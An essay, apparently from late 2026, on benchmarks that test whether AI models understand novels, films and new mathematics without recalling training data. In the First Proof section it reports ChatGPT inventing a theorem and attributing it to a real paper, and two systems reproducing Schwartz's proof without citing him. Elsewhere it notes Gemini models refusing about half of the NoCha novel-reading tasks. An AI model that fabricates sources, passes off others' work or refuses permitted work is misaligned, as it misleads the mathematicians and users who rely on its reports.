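In an early count for Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. Yet 402 forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of success in Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, which has a 2030 deadline, and the chance for a similar question about films was also 99%. The later deadline explains part of the difference. The rest is because Marcus wins if AI fails any three tasks, and the list includes Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre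 screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so Brundage could lose even if AI passed both story tasks.

### How much a model knows about a novel without the text

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read long documents, and it also turned out to be a good measure of how far novels have leaked into training data. It uses 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese, each with an informative entry in Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. A model wrote 11,584 questions, with answers, from the plot sections of these entries and matching passages from the books.

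Du and colleagues then kept only the questions whose answers a model with web search could confirm. They dropped questions whose keywords got few search results compared with other questions about the same book. Finally, they asked four leading models of 2025 to answer without the novel, and removed any question that at least one of them got right. Only 1,124 questions remained, and most of the others were removed in this last step. So for at least 45% of the original questions, at least one of the four models could give the right answer without the book.

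About 8% of the English questions remained after filtering, compared with 13% of the Chinese ones. This may be because the models had trained on more discussion of the English novels, although the other filters may also have affected the two groups differently.

The 45% would probably be lower for questions that a reader thought up. Questions based on an encyclopedia's plot summary cover the part of a novel that websites repeat most often. A model is much less likely to have learned from a review what a minor character was carrying in chapter 12.

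On the filtered questions, the highest closed-book score by any model was 11.7%. That is low enough for the test to be useful for the models tested, but it may not stay useful for long. The filter removed questions whose answers four particular models knew in 2025, and later models may know more. The web check also guarantees that the information needed to confirm each remaining answer was online when Du and colleagues built the test.

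Changing the characters' names does not solve this either. An earlier benchmark used a set of novels with the characters renamed. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these altered books, and the model recognised the originals and pointed out the changed names.

### NoCha's pairs of claims

Karpinska and colleagues used recent novels instead. Their test, NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Of the books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, and the other four are classics, which they included so they could publish a sample. The average book has about 98,500 words, or 127,000 tokens.

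The researchers chose the books by asking people which recent novels they had already read, and recruited 23 of these readers, 18 of them through the freelance site Upwork. Each reader wrote a true claim about a book and then a false one about the same event or character, with a short explanation. In about 30% of pairs, a language model supplied one of the two claims.

One pair concerns *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy novel in which a character called Nusis studies an object called a reagents key. The true claim is that, despite her skills, she can't work out what type of portal it opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the object is actually a cure for a poison. Somebody who has finished the book will know this, but searching the text for "portal" might not be enough to tell which claim is true.

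The model receives the entire book and one claim. It writes a paragraph of explanation and then answers true or false. It judges the other claim in the pair separately and earns credit only if it gets both right.

This scoring makes guessing much less profitable. A model that tosses a coin gets half of the individual claims right but only a quarter of the pairs. A model that answers "true" every time also gets half of the claims right, and it scores zero on pairs. Such habits are common in milder forms. The counts that Karpinska and colleagues published for true claims, false claims and pairs are enough to work out how the models failed:

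| Model | Pairs judged | Both right | Called both true | Called both false | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 344 | 134 | 124 | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 248 | 105 | 238 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 463 | 307 | 143 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 384 | 134 | 398 | 21 |

The models very rarely got both claims in a pair wrong. Nearly all their failures came from giving both claims the same answer, and every model except GPT-4o leaned strongly towards one answer. Claude 3 Opus tended to accept claims, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to reject them. GPT-4o judged 76.7% of individual claims correctly, which could suggest a decent grasp of the books, but Karpinska and colleagues required both answers in a pair to be right, and by that measure it scored 55.8%.

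In one example, a model judged a true claim and a false claim about the detective novel *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*. It correctly found the narrator's early hints about how the first victim dies when judging the true claim, but said there were no such hints when judging the false one.

A model that calls both claims false may still have understood the book, though. NoCha's prompt tells the model to answer "false" if any part of a statement is false, and some models apply this strictly. A true claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* describes one of the ghosts in a haunted manor as benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it because the text never says so outright, although the ghost keeps the heroine company, plays music to cheer her up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Most readers would call that ghost benevolent. The Marcus–Brundage task explicitly requires this sort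 of inference, so it is fair to count the answer as wrong, but the model had followed the plot.

### The results from 2024

GPT-4o scored highest, at 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 48.1%. The five models with downloadable weights all scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Some novels were too long for some models to process at once, so the models did not all judge the same books. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models judged, GPT-4o scored 58.2% and Claude 3 Opus 50.8%.

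To get a human score, Karpinska and colleagues hired other people who had read six of the books and asked them to judge 152 claims. These readers agreed with the original label on 148, or 97.4%. This score is for single claims, so it is comparable to GPT-4o's 76.7%. If the human errors were independent, people would judge both claims correctly in about 95% of pairs.

These numbers also show how much the word "reliably" matters in the bet, whose terms leave the pass mark to the judges. If the judges asked 20 true-or-false questions about a new novel and required a perfect score, a reader who is right 97.4% of the time would pass only 59% of the time, and GPT-4o would have passed about one time in 200.

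The models did worse on pairs that required more of the book, which helps explain why they found the task hard. Readers marked 121 pairs by how much of the book a person needs to judge them. The commercial models together got 59.8% of the pairs that depend on one or two sentences, 47.6% of those that depend on a longer passage, and 41.6% of those that need the whole book, which made up nearly half of the pairs. One claim about *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, for example, is that a man called John was the father of Emily's child. The book leaves this open for a long time. Much later, John tells the heroine, whose mother was Emily's baby, that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim on the grounds that the text never states who the father was.

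Simple searches do not need this kind of reasoning. A popular earlier test hides an unrelated sentence in a long document and asks the model to find it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on that test but only 40.2% on NoCha.

Karpinska and colleagues also used four short-story collections to test whether surrounding text distracts models. They asked about the same claims twice, first with only the relevant story and then with the full collection. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the full collection, while the Gemini models' scores were fairly steady. Because the questions and the evidence were the same both times, neither harder questions nor a lack of prior knowledge can explain the drop.

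The commercial models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary ones and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and science fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge may explain this pattern, because a model can use what it knows about the real world when a novel is set there. Length does not fully explain the pattern, since the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. But the claims about fantasy novels may have been harder for other reasons.

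A correct answer did not always mean that the model had understood. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for books they knew well. Among the pairs they labeled correctly, Claude 3 Opus gave a faulty explanation for 16.9%, GPT-4o for 21.7% and Gemini 1.5 Flash for 65.9%. In the train mystery, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that hints about the first death start only in chapter 11. As evidence, it cited a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon from the prologue. But the narrator mentions those as typical ingredients of a mystery prologue, and the victim dies of poison.

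### What has changed since

All of these scores are more than two years old and should not be treated as a limit on current models. NoCha's novels have also aged. Even in 2024 they were not equally new to every model, since 33 came out in 2023 and the tested version of GPT-4 Turbo had training data up to the end of that year. The NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. A model with a 2026 cutoff could have trained on reviews and summaries of those books too. Testers should give such a model the claims without the books before trusting a high NoCha score from it.

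SagaScale's more recent results are better for the models. Its English novels average over 250,000 tokens, about twice the length of NoCha's, and its questions require written answers instead of true or false. Du and colleagues tested 12 models and found that they generally struggled with long texts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as an exception. On questions about novels short enough for the model to take in whole, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 models all scored above 64.8% when given the full text.

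No model got more than 11.7% without the book, so most of those correct answers must have come from reading it. A perfect score may not be possible, because Du and colleagues checked 100 of the question-and-answer pairs by hand and found five that were not fully correct.

They also compared reading the full novel with searching it. In the simplest version of search, a program finds the three passages most similar to the question and shows the model only those. In a more flexible version, the model can make up to eight searches of its own. For novels that fitted within a model's limit, full reading beat the simple search by an average of 10.9 points and the flexible search by 4.4. Because the second gap is small, a model can apparently answer many of these questions from a few well-chosen extracts, so they may not test comprehension of the entire book.

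The result on NoCha was similar. When GPT-4o was given only 50 extracts chosen by a keyword search, on average 17% of the book, it still got 51.0% of the shared pairs right, compared with 58.2% when given the full text. With the extracts, it scored 41.4% on claims that need the book as a whole and 73.3% on claims that depend on a sentence or two.

### Serial fiction and unpublished stories

Fiction.liveBench uses stories from Fiction.live, a site where amateur writers publish and discuss their work. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories, which test whether a model can track the order of events and what the characters know. The creators cut each story to several lengths while keeping the details that matter, and ask the same question about every version.

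These stories are obscure, but models may have seen them in training because they are on a public website. The design handles this fairly well, because remembering a story should help a model about as much with the short version as with the long one. A fall in the score as the text gets longer is therefore still a sign of trouble with reading. An equally high score at every length is harder to interpret. With only 36 questions, small differences between models mean little.

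Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) also tested the effect of length in *Too Long, Didn't Model*. They asked seven leading models to summarise a novel's plot, describe its world and characters, and estimate how much time passes. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average NoCha book. This fits the short-story experiment, in which some models struggled with a story once it was part of a longer text. But the result is old by late 2026, and SagaScale's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that the limit had already risen for the best models.

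If a story has never been online, there is less doubt about whether a model saw it in training. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with writers who shared their unpublished short stories. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each summarised the stories, and the writers judged the summaries. All three models made factual mistakes in more than half of their summaries. They also tended to be vague and to misread difficult subtext.

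Writers are unusually well placed to judge summaries of their own stories because they know what they meant. But they may also mark a summary down for leaving out something they never put on the page. That could affect ratings for subtext, though it is a poor explanation for factual mistakes, such as attributing an action to the wrong character. Subbiah and colleagues found that automatic ratings, including those by language models, did not match the writers' ratings well. This makes the test hard to run cheaply, because people have to read the stories and judge the summaries.

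*Reading Subtext* is closer than NoCha to what Marcus and Brundage describe, because it asks models for summaries, which give them a chance to make things up. Neither study tested whether a model can summarise a story without giving away the ending.

### Guessing a film from its title

Ghermi, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced SF20K, a collection of about 20,000 amateur short films, in *Long Story Short*. To test how well GPT-4 could answer questions without a film's pictures or dialogue, they gave it only the title, the question and the possible answers. It scored 76.0% on MovieQA, an older test about commercial films, and 36.0% on the amateur films.

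Each MovieQA question has five possible answers. A model that knew 70% of the answers and guessed the others at random would score 76%, so 70% is a reasonable rough estimate of the share of questions GPT-4 could answer without watching anything. People wrote the questions from plot summaries on Wikipedia, and language models train on Wikipedia.

The 36.0% is still above chance. Some of these films may have descriptions online, and a model can guess some answers from the title and answer options. Testers should therefore subtract the title-only score even when they use obscure films.

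*Movie Facts and Fibs* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) applies NoCha's scoring to feature films. It uses more than 50 films, each 50 to 170 minutes long, and over 850 pairs of true and false claims. The claims concern memorable things that viewers can recall without rewatching the film, such as why a character acted or how one event led to another. The models did far worse than human viewers.

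The films have open licences, so other researchers can use them. Many films that anyone may copy are old, and summaries of them could have been online for decades. That hardly matters for the low scores in this study, because a model that failed despite some prior knowledge of a film followed it even less well than its score suggests. If a later model scored high, researchers would need to test whether it could answer from the title alone before giving the score much weight.

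### Does the model watch the picture?

*MovieRecapsQA* (2026) takes its questions from recap videos, in which people retell the plot of a film over clips from it. Removing the picture often improved the factual accuracy of models' answers, which is surprising because a person who only listened to a film would normally expect to miss things.

The models may get most of the story from the dialogue, while the images add mistakes. For example, a model might confuse two actors with similar hair and attribute the wrong actions to each. Another possibility is that the models' training data partly covered these commercial films, so removing the images does little harm. The first explanation seems more natural, because recall alone would explain why accuracy stayed the same but not why it rose.

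A model can score well on questions about a film by reading only the subtitles. That is a serious problem for the Marcus–Brundage film task, which requires the system to identify when to laugh. A model with only the dialogue could detect a witty reply but would miss a man in the background walking into a door. Testers would have to compare answers with and without the picture to see what it contributes, and include some questions that the dialogue does not answer.

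### Video made for a test

For DeepMind's *Perception Test* (2023), Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues had about 100 people around the world film 11,600 short videos, averaging 23 seconds each. The videos show situations designed to test abilities such as memory and a grasp of everyday physics. For example, a person might hide an object under one of several cups and move the cups around, and the model then has to say where the object is.

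People got 91.4% of the questions right, and the best video model at the time got 46.2%. Participants made the videos for the test, so no review or plot summary could have helped. DeepMind also held back some of the videos for evaluation, but it published the rest, so developers can drill their models on very similar ones. At 23 seconds, the videos are also too short to have a plot to follow. The test can show whether a model sees what happens in a video, which it needs to do to follow a film, but not whether it can connect a lie in the first scene to a divorce in the last.

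The models in these film studies are no longer the newest, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model of December 2026 could do. The novel task is probably closer to being solved than the film task. By 2025, the strongest models were clearly finding answers in long books they did not already know, but it was still unclear whether they made much use of the images when answering questions about films.

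### New, obscure or commissioned works

New mainstream works are the closest match to the bet, but they may draw on older material. A film released last week may be adapted from a 1995 novel, in which case a model trained on the book could identify the murderer. Sequels bring back characters whose history is already on fan sites. Critics often publish reviews before the release date. So the judges should choose an original story, and check its release date and early publicity against the model's training cutoff.

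Obscure works are less likely to have reviews and summaries in the training data, but the work itself may still be there, particularly if it is on a public site. Amateur stories and films may also differ from professional ones in ways that affect the score. A model could fail because the sound is bad or the plot makes no sense, even if it can follow a well-made film. Testing people on the same questions would reveal most of these cases.

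Works lent to the testers or commissioned by them give the best protection against recall, because the testers can ask the author where the work has been shared or published. So far, though, these works have been short stories and clips of a few seconds, and a model's success with a ten-page story is weak evidence that it can follow a 400-page novel.

Karpinska and colleagues say they keep NoCha's full data private because the books are under copyright and developers might train on the claims. They published only a sample about the classic novels, so outsiders can check only claims about books that the models have almost certainly trained on.

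Copyright can also interfere with the test itself. To run NoCha, testers must send the full text of each novel to the company that operates the model. In about 48% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash returned an error message about prohibited content instead of a judgement. Karpinska and colleagues think this was probably due to copyright. The Gemini scores therefore cover only about half of the pairs, and that half may not be a random sample.

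*Movie Facts and Fibs* uses openly licensed films, which can be shared, but models may already know about them. A tester who commissions a story can buy the right to publish it, but once it is public, it is no longer new to the next generation of models. One compromise is to let a few outside readers see the work and check the answers before the test, then publish everything once the work is no longer useful for testing.

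For the film task, Marcus and Brundage's judges could pick an original film in its opening week and write pairs of claims about it, including some that depend on sight gags or silent scenes. They could then test a model on the claims without web access, giving it first only the title and cast list, then the dialogue, and finally the full film. Viewers leaving the cinema could answer the same questions. The terms allow the judges months to decide, and taking that time would not spoil the test as long as the model's training ended before the film's publicity began.

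## What have unpublished mathematics problems shown?

Unpublished mathematics is easier to find than unpublished novels. A research paper usually rests on several smaller results, called lemmas, and months can pass between proving a lemma and publishing the paper. During that time, the mathematician knows the result is true and has a proof to compare with a model's. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians began in early 2026, collects such problems and gives them to AI systems.

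For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that had come up in real research and whose answers had never appeared online, in a talk or in any public forum. They wanted unpublished answers because AI systems had become so good at searching the literature that an ordinary test could not show whether a model had solved a problem or found the solution somewhere.

### February: ten questions and no referees

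The first batch had ten questions, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians published the questions, posted encrypted answers, and released the readable answers on February 13. When they gave the best public models one attempt at each question, the models struggled with many of them.

Anyone could take part and use any method. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes a back-and-forth between ChatGPT and the model being tested, and says that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts. Picking the best of four independent attempts would raise a 30% success rate to 76%, as long as someone could recognise a correct one. According to Harvard FAS, some of the public solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was hard to tell how much a mathematician had steered the AI. The February batch therefore has no official score.

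### June: the organisers run the test

The organisers ran every system themselves for the second batch, and Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *First Proof Second Batch*. Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless the service had zero data retention, meaning that the company did not store the conversation. This closed a gap in the February trials, when the organisers had refused permission to train on their chats but Google still kept them for three days and OpenAI for 30. Contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September. Before the test, each wrote down what was new in the proof and how hard the problem was, so nobody could revise that judgement after seeing the results.

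Four systems entered: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three academic harnesses, which were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Momus from Princeton, and a system from UCLA. Each received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help and no second try. The organisers allowed only publicly available models and published the logs afterwards. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and the three academic groups accepted these terms.

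About 30 specialists assessed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which. (A fortieth, ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 6, was missing because of faults in OpenAI's service.) Two or three referees reviewed each solution, and the editors then gave it one of four grades. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A proof with a gap passed only if a referee would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without checking the repair.

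Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, UCLA's system and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

Some contributors had recorded how long they needed to find their own solutions:

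| Problem | Contributors' effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The time a problem took people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs for the problem that had taken months, but none made substantial progress on the one that had taken a fraction of two weeks. On the latter, ChatGPT derived the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, Larry Guth. The paper is real, but ChatGPT had made up the theorem, which was essentially the result it had to prove.

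### Problem 2: a Möbius band made of triangles

You can make a Möbius band by giving a strip of paper a half twist and gluing the ends together, but only if the strip is long enough for its width. According to a 1977 conjecture, the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width. Richard Schwartz of Brown University worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025.

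For First Proof, he replaced the paper, which bends but doesn't stretch, with a band of flat triangles that change shape. In each triangle, the edge on the border of the strip gets shorter and the other two get longer. The task is to prove that √3 is still the limit. The proof has to show that every such band has a ratio above √3 and construct bands with ratios as close to √3 as anyone likes.

Schwartz worded the problem so that nobody could solve it just by applying his published theorem. A solver would have to either find a new proof or see that his paper was relevant, understand its argument and translate it to the new kind of band. He thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could do this fairly quickly, while somebody who didn't know it might need years. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" if an AI produced a correct solution unlike his own.

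Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. He finds two line segments on the strip that end up at right angles in the same plane, an arrangement he calls a T-pattern. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, keeping the terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA system reproduced the argument, lightly disguised, with the same four labels. Its bibliography included two much older works on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's. One referee, whom the organisers describe as easy to identify, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" there. ChatGPT followed Schwartz in the first half of its proof but cited his paper only as background to the second half.

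Momus's failed answer cited his theorem as if it settled the question. But the theorem is about bands whose lengths all stay fixed, and some lengths in these triangles change.

All three correct solutions passed with minor revisions, because the rules did not let referees give a correct, comprehensible proof a lower grade for bad citations. Abouzaid and colleagues say a human author who submitted such work would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

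None of the systems could have recalled a solution to this exact problem, since nobody had published one. It is harder to tell whether they recalled Schwartz's paper, because the test machines could fetch papers from the internet and a system may have taken the labels from a PDF it had just opened. The finished proof looks the same either way, so someone would have to check the logs. The translation also took some skill, since the models the organisers tried beforehand failed to solve the problem, though they had only 30 minutes. The second half of ProofCouncil's answer, which built a band from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees, was not Schwartz's.

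### How much did the literature supply?

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complains that reports of AI successes often leave out "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a whole solution that is already in print. Towards the other, it applies or combines known results in ways that can count as legitimate research.

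The first half of Problem 2 is fairly close to the first end. Problem 5, about an equation for a randomly disturbed quantity, is much further from it. ProofCouncil used a published tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, differently from the contributors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless, and the editors judged it novel.

Abouzaid and colleagues say that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. This is based on only ten problems, and at least two of them are evidence against it. Problem 7 asked about an object that its contributors had just defined, so there was little literature to copy, yet all four systems found a counterexample. The contributors of Problem 10 described their own argument as a version of one already published for a related kind of object, yet no system passed. ProofCouncil and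 ChatGPT had workable strategies but left out much of the technical argument that the new setting required.

### October: nine out of ten

The third batch allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used alone, solved seven. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

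Wrong answers now lost points, which gave a system a reason to leave a problem blank. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. A mathematician might prefer that to a system that solves four and submits plausible but wrong solutions to the other six, but the headline count of correct answers doesn't show how many wrong solutions a system submitted.

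The harness also made a large difference. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among the base models of both ProofCouncil and a harness called MerLean. ProofCouncil got nine, the model alone got seven, and MerLean got four. So a harness can apparently make a strong model do worse.

The fifth entrant, Humanize, solved nothing. It is a harness for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. First Proof concludes that open-weight models lag the best closed ones in research mathematics by substantially more than the four months or so that Epoch AI had measured on general tests. That may well be right, since referees found Humanize's answers generally weaker than those of GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. But Kimi K3 was tested with only one harness, so some of the failure could be due to Humanize rather than the model.

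### Is there a trend?

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Anyone | The organisers | The organisers |
| Standard for a correct answer | None | Minor revisions at most | A score of at least 0.5 |
| OpenAI's model alone | No official score | 5 | 7 |
| ProofCouncil | No official score | 6 | 9 |
| Problems solved by any system | No official count | 7 | 10 |

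First Proof says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June, which would put its June score at seven, but the published decisions add up to six. The seventh is presumably Problem 6. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would probably have solved it if OpenAI's service had not failed, because ProofCouncil's main base model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved it.

Ten problems are too few to measure the improvement. If the June and October sets were equally hard and OpenAI's model had not improved, its 12 correct answers could be treated as falling at random among the 20 problems. Seven or more of them would then fall in the October set about a third of the time. Under the same assumptions, at least nine of ProofCouncil's 15 correct answers would fall in the October set about 15% of the time.

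The sets were probably not equally hard either. A longer proof usually has more places to go wrong, so the October score may understate the improvement, although length is only a rough guide to difficulty. The organisers also changed the grading standard between the two batches.

AI has clearly become better at mathematics in 2026, even without the evidence from First Proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how dozens of open problems were resolved within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. First Proof's two batches can't reliably show how fast AI is improving.

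### Problems that earlier models failed

Before the June test, contributors tried their candidate problems on several strong models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The organisers then used ten problems that none of these models had solved. This was a reasonable way to exclude problems that a standard method or a nearby published proof would settle, but it means the score covers only problems that these models had already failed to solve.

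Imagine a pool of 100 problems. An old model can solve 40 of them and a new model 55, including 38 of the old model's 40. If the testers keep only the 60 problems that the old model failed, the new model solves 17 of these, or 28%. In general, if a test keeps only the old model's failures,

new model's score = (share the new model solves − share both solve) / (1 − share the old model solves)

which here is (0.55 − 0.38) / 0.60. The 28% is correct as an answer to a narrow question: how often does the new model succeed where the old one failed? It says little about how often the new model would help a mathematician with whatever came up that week, for which 55% is the better figure. Screening also distorts the comparison between the models. In the full pool, they are 15 points apart. On the screened set, the old model scores zero by construction and the gap is 28 points.

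Luck has an effect as well. A model that solves a certain problem in half of its attempts has an even chance of failing a single trial. The problem then stays in the test, and the same model may solve it next time without having improved. Momus was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the screening models, so its one pass out of ten was a score on problems its own base model had already failed. (A software fault had also corrupted some of Momus's runs.)

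Screening may have had only a modest effect in June. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* mentions a pool of about 20 questions, and the organisers dropped only two after the trials, both because of results already in the literature. The screening was weaker because they couldn't use ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest OpenAI model they later tested. It was not available with zero data retention, which they required to keep the problems secret.

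If a project screens each new batch against the latest models, its scores could stay at five out of ten for years while the models get much better. A rising score would mean that the models had improved faster than the screening made the problems harder.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, avoids some of these difficulties by testing each model on largely the same private problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems that could take experts weeks to solve. Each answer is a number or a formula, so a program can mark it. Many models can therefore be tested cheaply, but a model can get credit for a correct answer without a proof.

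Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best score in July 2025 was 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini, though other accounts put it at about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which tested models on the 48 problems that were not public, reports that GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

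Epoch AI had revised the set in June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, the new version has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public. A score of 97.6% would match 40 correct answers out of the other 41. The early and late scores therefore come from slightly different tests, but dropping a few problems cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points.

Leaks are a more serious worry, particularly because OpenAI, whose model set the record, has access to some of the problems. But leaks are unlikely to explain most of the rise. A few weeks later, the same model solved seven First Proof problems, which had been kept secret until the test.

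### Problems that nobody has solved

An open problem has no known answer that a model could have memorized. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI worked with Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for posing hundreds of them. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 papers.

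Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. Adamczewski and Bloom count 172 failed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, with between two and five on each.

One of the three extra solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős had worked on since 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling from 1 gives a set of n numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

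A problem that appears open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that the model had actually found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. This case belongs at the end of the spectrum where the full answer is already in print. The new set is less prone to this because specialists have studied most of its problems closely for decades, and someone would probably have noticed a solution.

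GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the First Proof problems but only 3% of these Erdős problems. One reason is that a mathematician had already solved each First Proof problem in 12 pages or fewer, whereas nobody knew whether the Erdős problems had short solutions. Writing a proof in Lean also adds work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. Finally, because the list includes only open problems, it leaves out any that AI had already solved. Bloom estimates that there were three to five Erdős problems of this calibre among them.

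Two out of 68 is also a small count, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 10%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI put about 4,000 problems to its model. Its October release covered 372 of them, and OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of those. The claimed solutions amount to about 6% of the 4,000, which is within that interval.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in that release. Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still open at their training cutoffs. This keeps published solutions out of the comparison, but the remaining problems will be those that increasingly strong models have failed to solve, so even a very good mathematician could score low on them.

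It is harder to say how much new mathematics the solutions contain. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* judged in mid-2026 that even the most impressive AI contributions had consisted of applying known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small, overlooked change to a method can solve a famous problem. Specialists will need time to work out which of the five solutions contain an important new idea.

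### New competition papers

School and university contests supply new problems free and on a fixed schedule. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, tests models on contest problems soon after their release. Its 2025 study used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between years, and found strong signs that models had trained on the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students.

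A newly released question may restate an old one. When the 2025 AIME came out, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web and found near-copies of at least three of the 15 questions on the first paper. The first question asks for the sum of the number bases b above 9 in which "17" divides "97". In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) is 56 more than 9b + 7, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves only b = 21 and b = 49. A model that had trained on the Quora page would only need to rewrite the question in terms of b and add the two solutions.

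Some models may have solved the question without having seen that page, because it is easy for a strong contestant. But near-copies are hard to avoid, because contest setters draw on many of the same ideas and mainly check that a question is fair to teenagers, who have read far less of the web than the models have.

Recent research papers are a more varied source of problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes two test sets, LemmaBench and arXivMath, whose creators took problems from new preprints because of the risk of contamination. The paper's own set, OpenConjecture, uses a random sample of conjectures from recent papers. First Proof's contributors choose which results to send in, and they may favour those with an elegant trick or a clean statement. A random sample would also include the dull and awkward problems that take up much of a mathematician's time.

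## What have new and private codebases shown?

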